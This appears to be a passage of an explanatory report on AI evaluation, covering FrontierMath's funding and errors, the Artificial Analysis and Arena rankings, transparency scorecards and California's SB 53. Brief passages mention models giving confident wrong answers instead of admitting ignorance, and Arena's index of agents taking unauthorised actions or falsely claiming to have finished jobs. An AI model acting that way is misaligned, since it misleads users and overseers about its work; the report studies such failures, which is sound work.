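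The comparison also assumes that the two sets are equally hard. If the held-out Tier 4 problems are easier, that could hide the effect of a leak. Models from Google and Anthropic provide a check, because neither company has had OpenAI's access. If their models show the same gap between the two sets, the difficulty of the problems explains it.

A company can also benefit from a benchmark without training on it. It can run the problems on dozens of experimental models and keep whichever methods score best. Several people raised this under the original post, and one argued that most of the gain in capability comes from such frequent testing. A holdout set would not reveal this practice, because a model improved in this way is also better at unseen problems. The score would be accurate, but mathematicians who thought they were helping outsiders monitor AI would have helped a developer build it.

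Disclosure resolves that complaint only if contributors are told before they do the work. Epoch AI now promises to tell them about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Such notices have become routine. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the one about OpenAI beside its chart. When Elon Musk's company xAI paid for a test of its Grok 4 model, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and published a Tier 4 score of 2%.

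None of this changed OpenAI's exclusive access to FrontierMath. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies, governments and donors jointly fund evaluators, so that no evaluator depends on any one funder. That would have been hard to arrange for FrontierMath. Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders before settling on OpenAI, so the realistic alternative may have been a smaller test or none at all.

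### Errors in two problems out of five

Tier 4 launched with 50 problems, which professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote as short research projects. AI solved the last of them fourteen months after the launch, although Epoch AI had expected that some might remain "unsolved by AI for decades".

| Date | System | Tier 4 score on private problems | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | original |
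| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% (15 of 48) | original |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 of 48) | original |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (40 of 41) | revised |

By January, all models together had solved 17 of the 48 private problems at least once. The May result comes from *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which describes an unusually careful procedure. Epoch AI's staff typed the problems into Google's system, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. But the system had no limit on computation, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

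The test changed between May and September. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. After human review, it released a second version on 12 June. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 7% to 10%, according to Miller.

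Many of these errors probably made AI look weaker than it was, because a model that solves a problem correctly loses the point if the stored answer is wrong. If no correct solution could earn a point on the 19 faulty Tier 4 problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 62% on the original version, and Google's 23 solutions would amount to about three quarters of the sound problems. This is the worst case, since some errors were minor and models could still find the answer to some faulty problems. But a reader who saw 48% in May and concluded that AI could solve about half the test may have been badly misled.

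The errors probably went uncorrected for longer because only Epoch AI and OpenAI had access to most of the problems. Keeping problems secret helps protect a benchmark from contamination, but it can also prevent outside mathematicians from finding and correcting mistakes.

In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews to audit AI benchmarks and provide a consistent source of information on their quality, as Stewart reports in that month's issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Each benchmark reviewed is labeled as verified, flawed, or lacking enough information to decide. FrontierMath is a strong argument for such audits, and for having someone other than a benchmark's maker do them, because its expert authors and reviewers missed so much.

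### What remains useful after saturation

OpenAI's launch announcement of 3 September, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates" Tier 4. Nine days later, the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (Sina, 2026) said that Astra had solved the last unsolved problem and that Epoch AI agreed.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that the chart's score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% within about a day, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%. OpenAI said it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few points between runs. Each of the 41 private problems is worth 2.4 points, so the three Fable scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers, and the drop of almost ten points was a difference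 of only four problems.

The 41 problems left in Tier 4 also bear on the funding dispute. OpenAI had access to 28 of the tier's private problems, and Epoch AI held out 20. The revision removed seven problems, so at least 13 held-out problems must remain if the access terms haven't changed. Astra missed only one problem in all, so it must have solved at least 12 that OpenAI was not supposed to have, which memorised solutions can't explain. However, Epoch AI has to send the questions to a company's servers to test its models, and the company could in principle collect them and work out the answers. There is no sign in the published scores that OpenAI did this.

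A saturated test can still show when a model first became able to answer almost any research-level question of this type. It is also useful for comparing weaker and cheaper models, and for tracking how fast the price of a given score falls. In September it still distinguished Astra, which solved 40 problems, from Fable 5.1, which solved 34. But it cannot show how much better the next model is than Astra.

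### Problems without a known answer

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* introduced a successor to the test, FrontierMath: Open Problems, with 14 problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. A grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the pilot. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry, known as the Mathieu group M23. Nobody knows how to find such a polynomial, but a computer can quickly check whether a proposed one works. Each problem comes with a program, called a verifier, that does this.

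The benchmark measures whether AI can add to mathematical knowledge and how significant those additions are. Mathematicians grade the problems in advance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", which makes it harder to dismiss a problem as trivial once it is solved. Solved problems are removed from the benchmark, so models get no percentage score. Failures are harder to interpret than successes because some problems may have no solution of the required form. Epoch AI estimates in *About FrontierMath* that this is true of between 10% and 40% of them.

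The ownership rules for Open Problems respond directly to the earlier dispute. Epoch AI alone owns the problem set, sells access to the verifiers to any buyer, and has committed never to make that access exclusive. Nobody can train on the solutions, because none exist yet. At the full launch in July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer, though its rivals could now buy the same access.

In September 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom published *FrontierMath Erdős*, a further test with no secret problems or answers. It consists of 68 open conjectures, mostly by the mathematician Paul Erdős, written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture, so there is no stored answer that could be wrong. Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%, in the same month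 that it saturated Tier 4. The other four resolved none.

Astra also disproved a conjecture that dates back to 1931, but the attempt cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra's total rose to five, for more than $220,000 of computation. Announcements of AI breakthroughs often omit the failures and the costs, while testing on a fixed list of problems with a fixed budget shows both. The 3% score may understate Astra's ability, because a model can find a correct argument but run out of budget while translating it into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom also admit that the choice of problems is one mathematician's personal judgement.

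Human graders can assess things that neither a verifier nor Lean is built to judge, such as whether a solution credits earlier work. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty experts grade written solutions to ten problems. Astra solved seven of the problems for $36, but only four of its ten solutions adequately credited earlier work.

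## Two public rankings of AI models, Artificial Analysis and Arena

Few organisations need a model that can do research mathematics. Organisations choosing a model for everyday work can consult two well-known rankings. Artificial Analysis ranks models by their results on tests it runs, and Arena ranks them by its users' votes.

### What the Intelligence Index contains

Artificial Analysis began as a side project. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026), Micah Hill-Smith recalls that he was building a legal research assistant in 2023 and found that almost nobody was independently comparing models on accuracy, speed and cost. He and George Cameron launched the site in January 2024. Its main product is the Intelligence Index, which now combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories.

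| Category | Tests, with their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, office workflows across several apps (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long professional documents (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to open-source software (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, command-line tasks (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, research workflows (15%); CritPt v2, hard physics problems (10%) |
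| General | AA-Omniscience, factual questions (15%); HLE-Diamond, expert exam questions (10%) |

The firm chooses these weights itself, whereas Epoch AI's index estimates each test's difficulty from the scores. Half of the total score comes from tests of office work and programming, which suits a firm that sells to businesses. The tests are mostly text and in English, so the total is of little use to someone who wants a tutor in Swahili.

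The firm has to keep replacing tests as they saturate. For example, it dropped 30 of CritPt's 70 problems from the index because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. The index was on version 3 when Latent Space interviewed the founders for its first episode of 2026 and has since reached version 5, so scores from that time are not comparable with scores from December.

Tests worth 60% of the index use an AI judge for at least part of the marking, because a simple program cannot assess the quality of work such as a business report. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis draws each judge from a panel of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. In four other tests, worth 45% of the index, the only AI judge is an OpenAI model, although the index also ranks OpenAI's models. There is little room for favouritism in AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, where the judge compares a short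 answer with a stored one. There is more in FrontierCode, where the judge applies a list of criteria to a piece of software, though automatic tests also count. Artificial Analysis told Latent Space that an earlier judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, showed no bias towards its own work.

### Why the firm runs every test itself

Hill-Smith says Artificial Analysis could not rely on AI companies' own scores because each company prompts its models differently, and a few points can decide a comparison. His example is Google, which wanted Gemini 1.0 Ultra to beat GPT-4 on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and gave it 32 worked examples for every topic. Artificial Analysis runs all models under the same conditions.

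A company could also cheat by giving testers a better model than its customers get. This is a particular risk with pre-release access, when testers use a model before the public can. Artificial Analysis sometimes gets such access through a private connection to the company's servers, and it can't see which model is answering. It therefore also opens accounts under other names and runs the tests as an ordinary customer. It tells the companies about this "mystery shopper" policy, and according to Hill-Smith, none has ever objected, because each wants to be sure that its rivals can't cheat either.

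Anonymous accounts can't stop companies from tuning their models to the tests. Hill-Smith points out that models have become exceptionally good at competition mathematics, which is only partly relevant to what people use them for. The only remedy he sees is to keep making new tests.

New tests are expensive, however. At the start, all the firm's testing cost a few hundred dollars, which the founders paid themselves. A model now has to make about 6,400 attempts at questions and tasks to get a score on the index. About 1,550 of these are at agent tasks, which may each take dozens or hundreds of steps. GDP.pdf is worth only 5% of the index, but each model has to read about 23,000 pages for it, counting all five attempts at each task. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that startups and academic labs are finding it hard to afford to test reasoning models. If that continues, the public will depend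 on a few well-funded organisations to check what AI companies claim.

The repeated attempts make the scores more precise. Hill-Smith aims for a margin of error of about one point either way on the index, so a one-point lead may be due to chance.

Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's speed, its price and the cost of running the index on it. To show why the cost of a whole task matters, the founders cite GPT-5, which cost more per token than other models but solved one customer-service benchmark in fewer turns and was cheaper overall.

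### What one rank hides

A model's overall score can combine very different results. In a guide to the index, Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall but 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science. To help buyers see such differences, Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for professions. Its finance and accounting index gives 30% of the weight to multi-step office tasks and 25% to business knowledge.

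The general index is also of little use for judging how a model handles questions it can't answer. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On AA-Omniscience, Astra gave a wrong answer instead of saying that it didn't know on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm calls this percentage the hallucination rate. In October, it had reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

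The rate covers only the questions that a model does not answer correctly, so the number of wrong answers also depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a bold model and a cautious model, with invented accuracies, are each asked 100 questions.

| | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 50 |
| Guess rate on the other questions | 59% | 4% |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 2 |
| Questions left unanswered | 16 | 48 |
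| Points towards the index, out of 15 | 8.05 | 9.80 |

The bold model gets ten more answers right, but also twelve times as many wrong. The index penalises this only lightly. The guess rate has a weight of 5%, so the gap between 59% and 4% is worth 2.75 points out of 100, which a lead of 11 points in the coding category would cancel.

On these numbers, the cautious model is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That is surely true of questions about drug doses, but it may not be true of requests for birthday party ideas.

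### How votes become ratings

Arena started at the University of California, Berkeley, in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. A visitor types in any question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. According to Arena, by June 2026 the site had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

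It would be unfair to rank models by their share of wins, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead gives each model a rating *R* and uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win 64% of the time, one with a 50-point lead 57%, and one with a 10-point lead only 51%. As with Epoch AI's index, the ratings come from a statistical fit, and two models can be compared without a direct matchup if shared opponents connect them.

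Arena uses the ratings' margins of error to calculate each model's "rank spread", the best and worst places it could have. For example, a model listed fifth might have a spread from second to ninth. If its spread overlaps with the fourth-listed model's, the two are tied.

The votes measure which answers people like, and a company can tune a model to be liked. In April 2025, a version of Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick did well on Arena. Meta had customised it to appeal to voters, and it differed from the version that people could download. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model.

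### The case against Arena

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Arena of favouring a few large companies. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, and they disclose this. They analysed about two million battles (Arena's term for its comparisons) involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 battles from the site and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves.

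"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena's main leaderboard in the three months before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 in the same period, and academic labs tested none. A company could see the scores of all its variants, release the one it liked best and leave the other scores unpublished.

The large companies also received far more data. Google's models accounted for 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's for 20.4%. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, accounted for 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models for 8.9%. This is partly because Arena showed some models much more often than others. On the busiest day for each company, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the startup Reka never exceeded 3.3%.

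A company can train its models on the questions that Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark made from such questions. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, but it improved little on other tasks.

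The last complaint is about models that Arena withdrew. Of the 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles without announcement, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Almost two thirds of the 205 were open models. A withdrawn model keeps a rating based on old questions and old opponents, so comparing it with newer models becomes less reliable.

In a point-by-point reply, Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the paper of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. But the two groups of open models that Singh and colleagues list add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree. Arena also objected that the training experiment proves nothing about human voters, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models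 may not hold for one trained specifically on this kind of question. The experiment makes an advantage on Arena plausible but doesn't show how large it is.

They also disagree about whether private testing was secret. Arena said its policy had been public since March 2024, and LMSYS (2024), the policy of the group that then ran the site, has a section on unreleased models. However, Arena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every company may test several variants, which suggests that the old version did not. Arena also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Any company could therefore ask for such tests, but this was of little use to a university lab that didn't know about them.

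### The best of 27 scores

Suppose a company tests 27 variants that are all equally good and publishes only the highest score. Each score will be a little above or below the true value by chance. The highest of the 27 will be, on average, two standard errors above the true value.

The standard error depends on the number of votes. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.25/3,000), or 0.9 percentage points, which corresponds to about 6 rating points. The published score would therefore be about 13 points too high, close to Arena's own estimate of 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

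Singh and colleagues give much higher figures from a simulation, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena fairly objected that these figures depend on how different the researchers assumed the variants were. The first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, and the second about 27. Differences that large would mostly be real differences in how much voters like the variants. The company would then be publishing a roughly accurate score for the variant voters liked best, although it may have tuned that variant to their tastes.

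Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the difference is noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. That is true, but a company that makes 27 attempts and publishes the best can benefit from this noise. Willison criticised Arena's early replies for not addressing this point. He added that publishing the discarded scores would help people see how good each company is at building useful models.

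An error of 13 points makes little difference to a user, because it would raise a model's expected win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to 52%. But if four models are within 17 points of each other, the same error could move a model about three places in the ranking, and companies advertise their rank.

Arena is right that the error shrinks over time, because votes cast after release are free from this selection. If 3,000 votes before release produce an error of 13 points, 2,000 votes after release reduce it to about 8, and 27,000 reduce it to about 1. However, a company usually announces its model's rank at launch, when the error is largest.

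### What Arena changed

Arena changed its rules within a month. LMArena (2025) published a policy on 27 May that openly allowed all companies to test several variants. If a company tested more than 10 at once, Arena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release. In September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, it extended the provisional label to every model that had been tested anonymously. The newer rule covers more models but is vaguer, because it requires only "enough fresh votes".

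Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) added a rule that addresses the problem with Llama 4. Companies that want a public score before a model's official launch must confirm in writing that the model on Arena is identical to the one they will release.

The table compares Singh and colleagues' five requests with the rules in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of late October 2026.

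| Request | Arena's current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, including private ones | Arena shares private results only with the developer |
| Limit the number of private variants, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several, if Arena has capacity |
| Withdraw equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
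| List all withdrawn models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has fully met only the last request. It still allows the selective publication that Singh and colleagues most wanted to end, and relies on fresh votes and a warning label to correct for it. In May 2025, Arena committed to publishing all the votes behind the public leaderboard so that anyone could reproduce it, but its current policy commits it to releasing only "a fraction of the data".

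Arena still looks for faults in its own method. In May 2026, its *Leaderboard Changelog* reported two biases in a new type of battle that interrupts an ordinary chat. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena added a term to its formula to correct for each bias.

### Who pays for the rankings

Artificial Analysis has two sources of income. Businesses subscribe to its reports, which help them decide, for example, whether to rent chips or buy access to a model. It also runs private tests for businesses and for companies that build AI. The founders say nobody pays to be on the public site and nobody can pay for better results.

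Arena earned nothing from its tests until September 2025, when it began selling a service called AI Evaluations to AI companies and other businesses. Customers get test results based on Arena users' reactions, along with samples of the underlying feedback (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Sales reached an annual rate of $30 million by January 2026 and $100 million by June. In October, investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). One of them, Andreessen Horowitz, had already invested in the January round (The Next Web, 2026).

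Both firms therefore take money from companies they rank, as Epoch AI does. Both also have a strong reason to stay honest, because a ranking that people believe is for sale would soon be worthless. The conflict of interest is sharper at Arena, because what it sells can help a customer rise in its public ranking. Sacra explains that AI companies can test unfinished models on the same users whose votes decide the ranking. A rich company can buy more of this testing than a university lab can, which could give it an advantage even if Arena counts every vote correctly.

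Artificial Analysis pays for every answer it tests, so independent testing becomes more expensive as benchmarks get harder. Arena's users supply the questions and judgements in exchange for access to the models. Arena can therefore collect far more data than a firm that pays expert markers could afford, but it can't choose who votes or what they ask about.

### What a buyer and a citizen can learn

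A buyer can use Artificial Analysis to draw up a shortlist. The most useful figures are the score in the category closest to the buyer's own work, the cost per task and, if mistakes would have serious consequences, the guess rate. Arena's ratings are more relevant to a company that wants a chatbot its customers will enjoy using than to an accountant, because voters may not notice a wrong figure in a well-written answer. A trial on a few dozen of the buyer's own tasks will probably be more informative than a small difference in rank in either ranking.

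Citizens can see which companies are ahead, whether their rivals are catching up and how open models compare with proprietary ones. Both tables show less clearly whether a model is safe. The Intelligence Index mainly measures capability, though it gives a small weight to guessing and models lose some marks for breaking rules. A high rating on Arena shows that a model is popular.

Arena has started to measure behaviour that worried citizens might care about more. Its Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, uses real sessions in which AI agents carry out tasks for users. It tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a job. Such measures can have flaws that are hard to spot. Until September, Arena's score for how well agents respond to correction counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes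 had more chances to pass, and one that made none earned no credit.

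## Scoring and requiring disclosure by AI companies

Anyone can test a released model, but only the company that built it knows what data went into it, how much electricity the training used and what the company's own tests showed. Epoch AI can estimate a few of these facts from outside, but the public depends on companies to disclose most of them.

The best-known attempt to measure how much AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other universities have published since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that people use to build other products.

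### A hundred yes-or-no questions

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models, with one point for each yes. Of these questions, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use after release. They include whether the company says what the model cost to build, whether it publishes the results of risk tests when it releases the model, and whether it says how heavily people use it. Two researchers score every answer separately and then settle their disagreements. In 2025 they initially agreed on 89% of 1,300 scores.

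Only public information counts, but the way the researchers collect it has changed. In 2023 they searched for it themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to fill in reports and then published them, so a company could earn points by revealing something new. In 2025 only seven companies filled one in. The researchers compiled reports on six others, with help from an AI agent that found material they had missed on 8 to 17 questions per company.

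Companies see their scores before publication and can contest them. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that all ten companies replied in 2023 and eight disputed some scores. In 2025, this stage raised the average score by almost 10 points and the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, by 19. The index therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering.

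The standard is lenient in places. Under the 2025 rules, a company that trains its model on rented machines can get the point for energy use by saying it lacks the figure and naming the supplier that has it. The researchers also score whether a company has made a specific statement, without auditing whether it is true.

### Results of the three editions

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2024 results. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists the December 2025 edition as current.

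| Edition | Companies | Average | Range | Weakest areas, with share of points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12–54 | Impact on society (11%); data workers and computing (17%) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33–85 | Access to training data (7%); impact on society (15%) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14–95 | Properties of the training data (15%); usage (25%); computing (26%) |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the main facts about the environmental impact of training. Only IBM and Writer, a startup that sells to businesses, said what their models cost to build. Their models are small and cost about $10 million and $7–8 million respectively. Wan and colleagues note that the companies whose models took the most computation, by Epoch AI's estimates, disclose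 the least about it.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the benchmarks it reports. That overlap is the most important information for anyone worried about leaked test questions, but outsiders can only guess at it from the scores.

### How much of the fall was real

Both the questions and the companies changed, so the drop from 58 to 41 doesn't necessarily mean that openness collapsed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) said that later editions would adjust the questions as the technology developed. In 2025, 55 of the 100 questions were new, 36 were revised and nine stayed the same. Many became harder. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

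The change in which companies were scored matters even more. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions saw their average fall by 6 points, from about 55 to 49, while the average for the whole index fell by 17. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22 in 2025, while the five developers that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024. So roughly two thirds of the overall fall comes from scoring different companies, and harder questions may explain much of the rest.

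Six companies have been in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

Some of the decline was real, because companies stopped disclosing particular facts. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing. Neither did so in 2025. Meta published a detailed technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4.

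### Documents and openness

EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds and releases open models, criticized the index within weeks of its launch. It argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product rather than openness. A researcher who wants to check a claim about a model needs its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its data and its evaluation code. By EleutherAI's count, weights and training data were worth three points out of 100, and a project that released everything researchers care about could score as low as 30. GPT-4 scored 48, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it made the model.

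The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, a free model that an international group of researchers built in public. It lost points for not reporting how many people it affected, which its makers could learn only by spying on whoever downloaded it. It also lost points for not disclosing facts that were in fact in its research paper. The critics put the correct score at 85, at least 31 points above the index's score. They disclosed that they had a stake in the result, because they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had.

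They also predicted that companies would hire people to write documents just to meet the criteria. They wrote that a gun company does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries.

The index's researchers replied that a developer who releases weights can earn points on six questions. EleutherAI found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six. An earlier version of the critics' text, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023), overlooked the sixth point, which does require open weights. EleutherAI acknowledges the oversight in its version.

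Later editions addressed some of the objections. The 2025 edition gives credit for reproducible tests only if the company publishes the code and prompts, and it leaves out academic and nonprofit developers, for whom many of the questions made little sense. But each question still counts for one point, so publishing a change log for the model earns as much as releasing the weights. All 13 companies got the points for a change log and for terms of use, documents that any software company would write anyway.

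EleutherAI is right that the total is a poor guide for researchers who want to rebuild or inspect a model, but the other questions can still be useful. A regulator may care more about security incidents than about weights, and releasing weights doesn't disclose those incidents. In 2025 the five companies with open models averaged 50 points and the eight with closed models 35, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed little about how they made their open models. Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights. The answers to the individual questions, which the researchers publish, are more useful to readers than the total.

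### Promises to the White House

In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including to test models for dangerous abilities, protect their weights from theft and report publicly on safety. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence of compliance in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

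The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 scored zero. No company got the point for supporting initiatives that help citizens understand the technology.

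A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company may guard its weights well and say nothing about it. Some high scores are equally uninformative. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those without models that generate them passed automatically. Vague wording also made scoring harder, since the companies had promised things like "protecting children" without saying what would count. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the answers, well below the rate for the transparency index.

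The study also has no measurements from before the commitments, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Wang and colleagues conclude more narrowly that future commitments should be precise, fit each company's business and require companies to publish evidence, for example in a report six months later.

The two scorecards rank companies very differently. OpenAI came first on its promises but scored 35 on the 2025 transparency index, while IBM scored 53% on its promises and 95 on the index. The scorecards are several months apart, but most of the difference probably comes from what they measure. The White House promises were about safety, where the leading developers have large teams and policies to show. A third of the transparency index is about the resources that go into a model, which those developers treat as trade secrets.

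### What California's advisers recommended

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. He asked a group of academics for advice on what to do instead. Their report of June 2025, by Bommasani and colleagues, does not argue for or against any bill, but it recommends a policy of "trust but verify":

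- companies should publish more about how they acquire data, keep models secure, test them before release and affect the public afterwards;
- the law should protect employees who report dangers, and outside researchers who test models in good faith;
- a reporting system should collect cases of harm after release, as regulators do for other products;
- the thresholds that decide which companies a rule covers should follow from the rule's purpose and change with the technology.

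The argument for this is that governments don't know enough about AI. Bommasani and colleagues accept that the science of testing AI is immature, and they favour policies that generate evidence for later policies. Reports of harm, for instance, could show officials which problems existing agencies can handle and where those agencies need new powers.

Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, also leads the transparency index, co-wrote the White House study and helped to write the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. He therefore helped to produce both the evidence that companies disclose too little and the advice to make them disclose more, so the two are not independent. Sceptics can still check the scores and the reasons for them, because both are public.

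### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. As signed, its four main requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
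| A safety framework that explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk | The public | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days |
| A report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | The public | By the time of release |
| A summary of catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and reports to the office in writing |
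| A report of any critical safety incident | The same office | Within 15 days |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the company must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects certain employees who report such dangers.

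Companies may black out parts of the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The public can't obtain the incident reports under California's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries of them from 2027. In the law's first year, the public therefore sees mainly what companies write about themselves.

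Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is a modest sum for these companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1 million on computing and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity, which may deter a company more than the fine.

SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish their training data, energy use or number of users, which are among the areas where the transparency index found the least disclosure. It does more about risk, where the index also found gaps. Only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 index tested for risks before release and published the results at the time, and only seven disclosed the level of risk they would consider unacceptable. Europe's AI Act requires a public summary of training data, with penalties from August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores in future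 editions.

### What publicity achieved

Supporters of scorecards hope that publicity alone will make companies disclose more. The rise in scores between the first two editions seems to support them. The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, and the 14 developers in the 2024 edition each disclosed new facts on about 17 questions. Writer, for example, revealed that training its model used 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. Three companies submitted the same model both times, so a change in the model can't explain their higher scores. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta six and OpenAI one.

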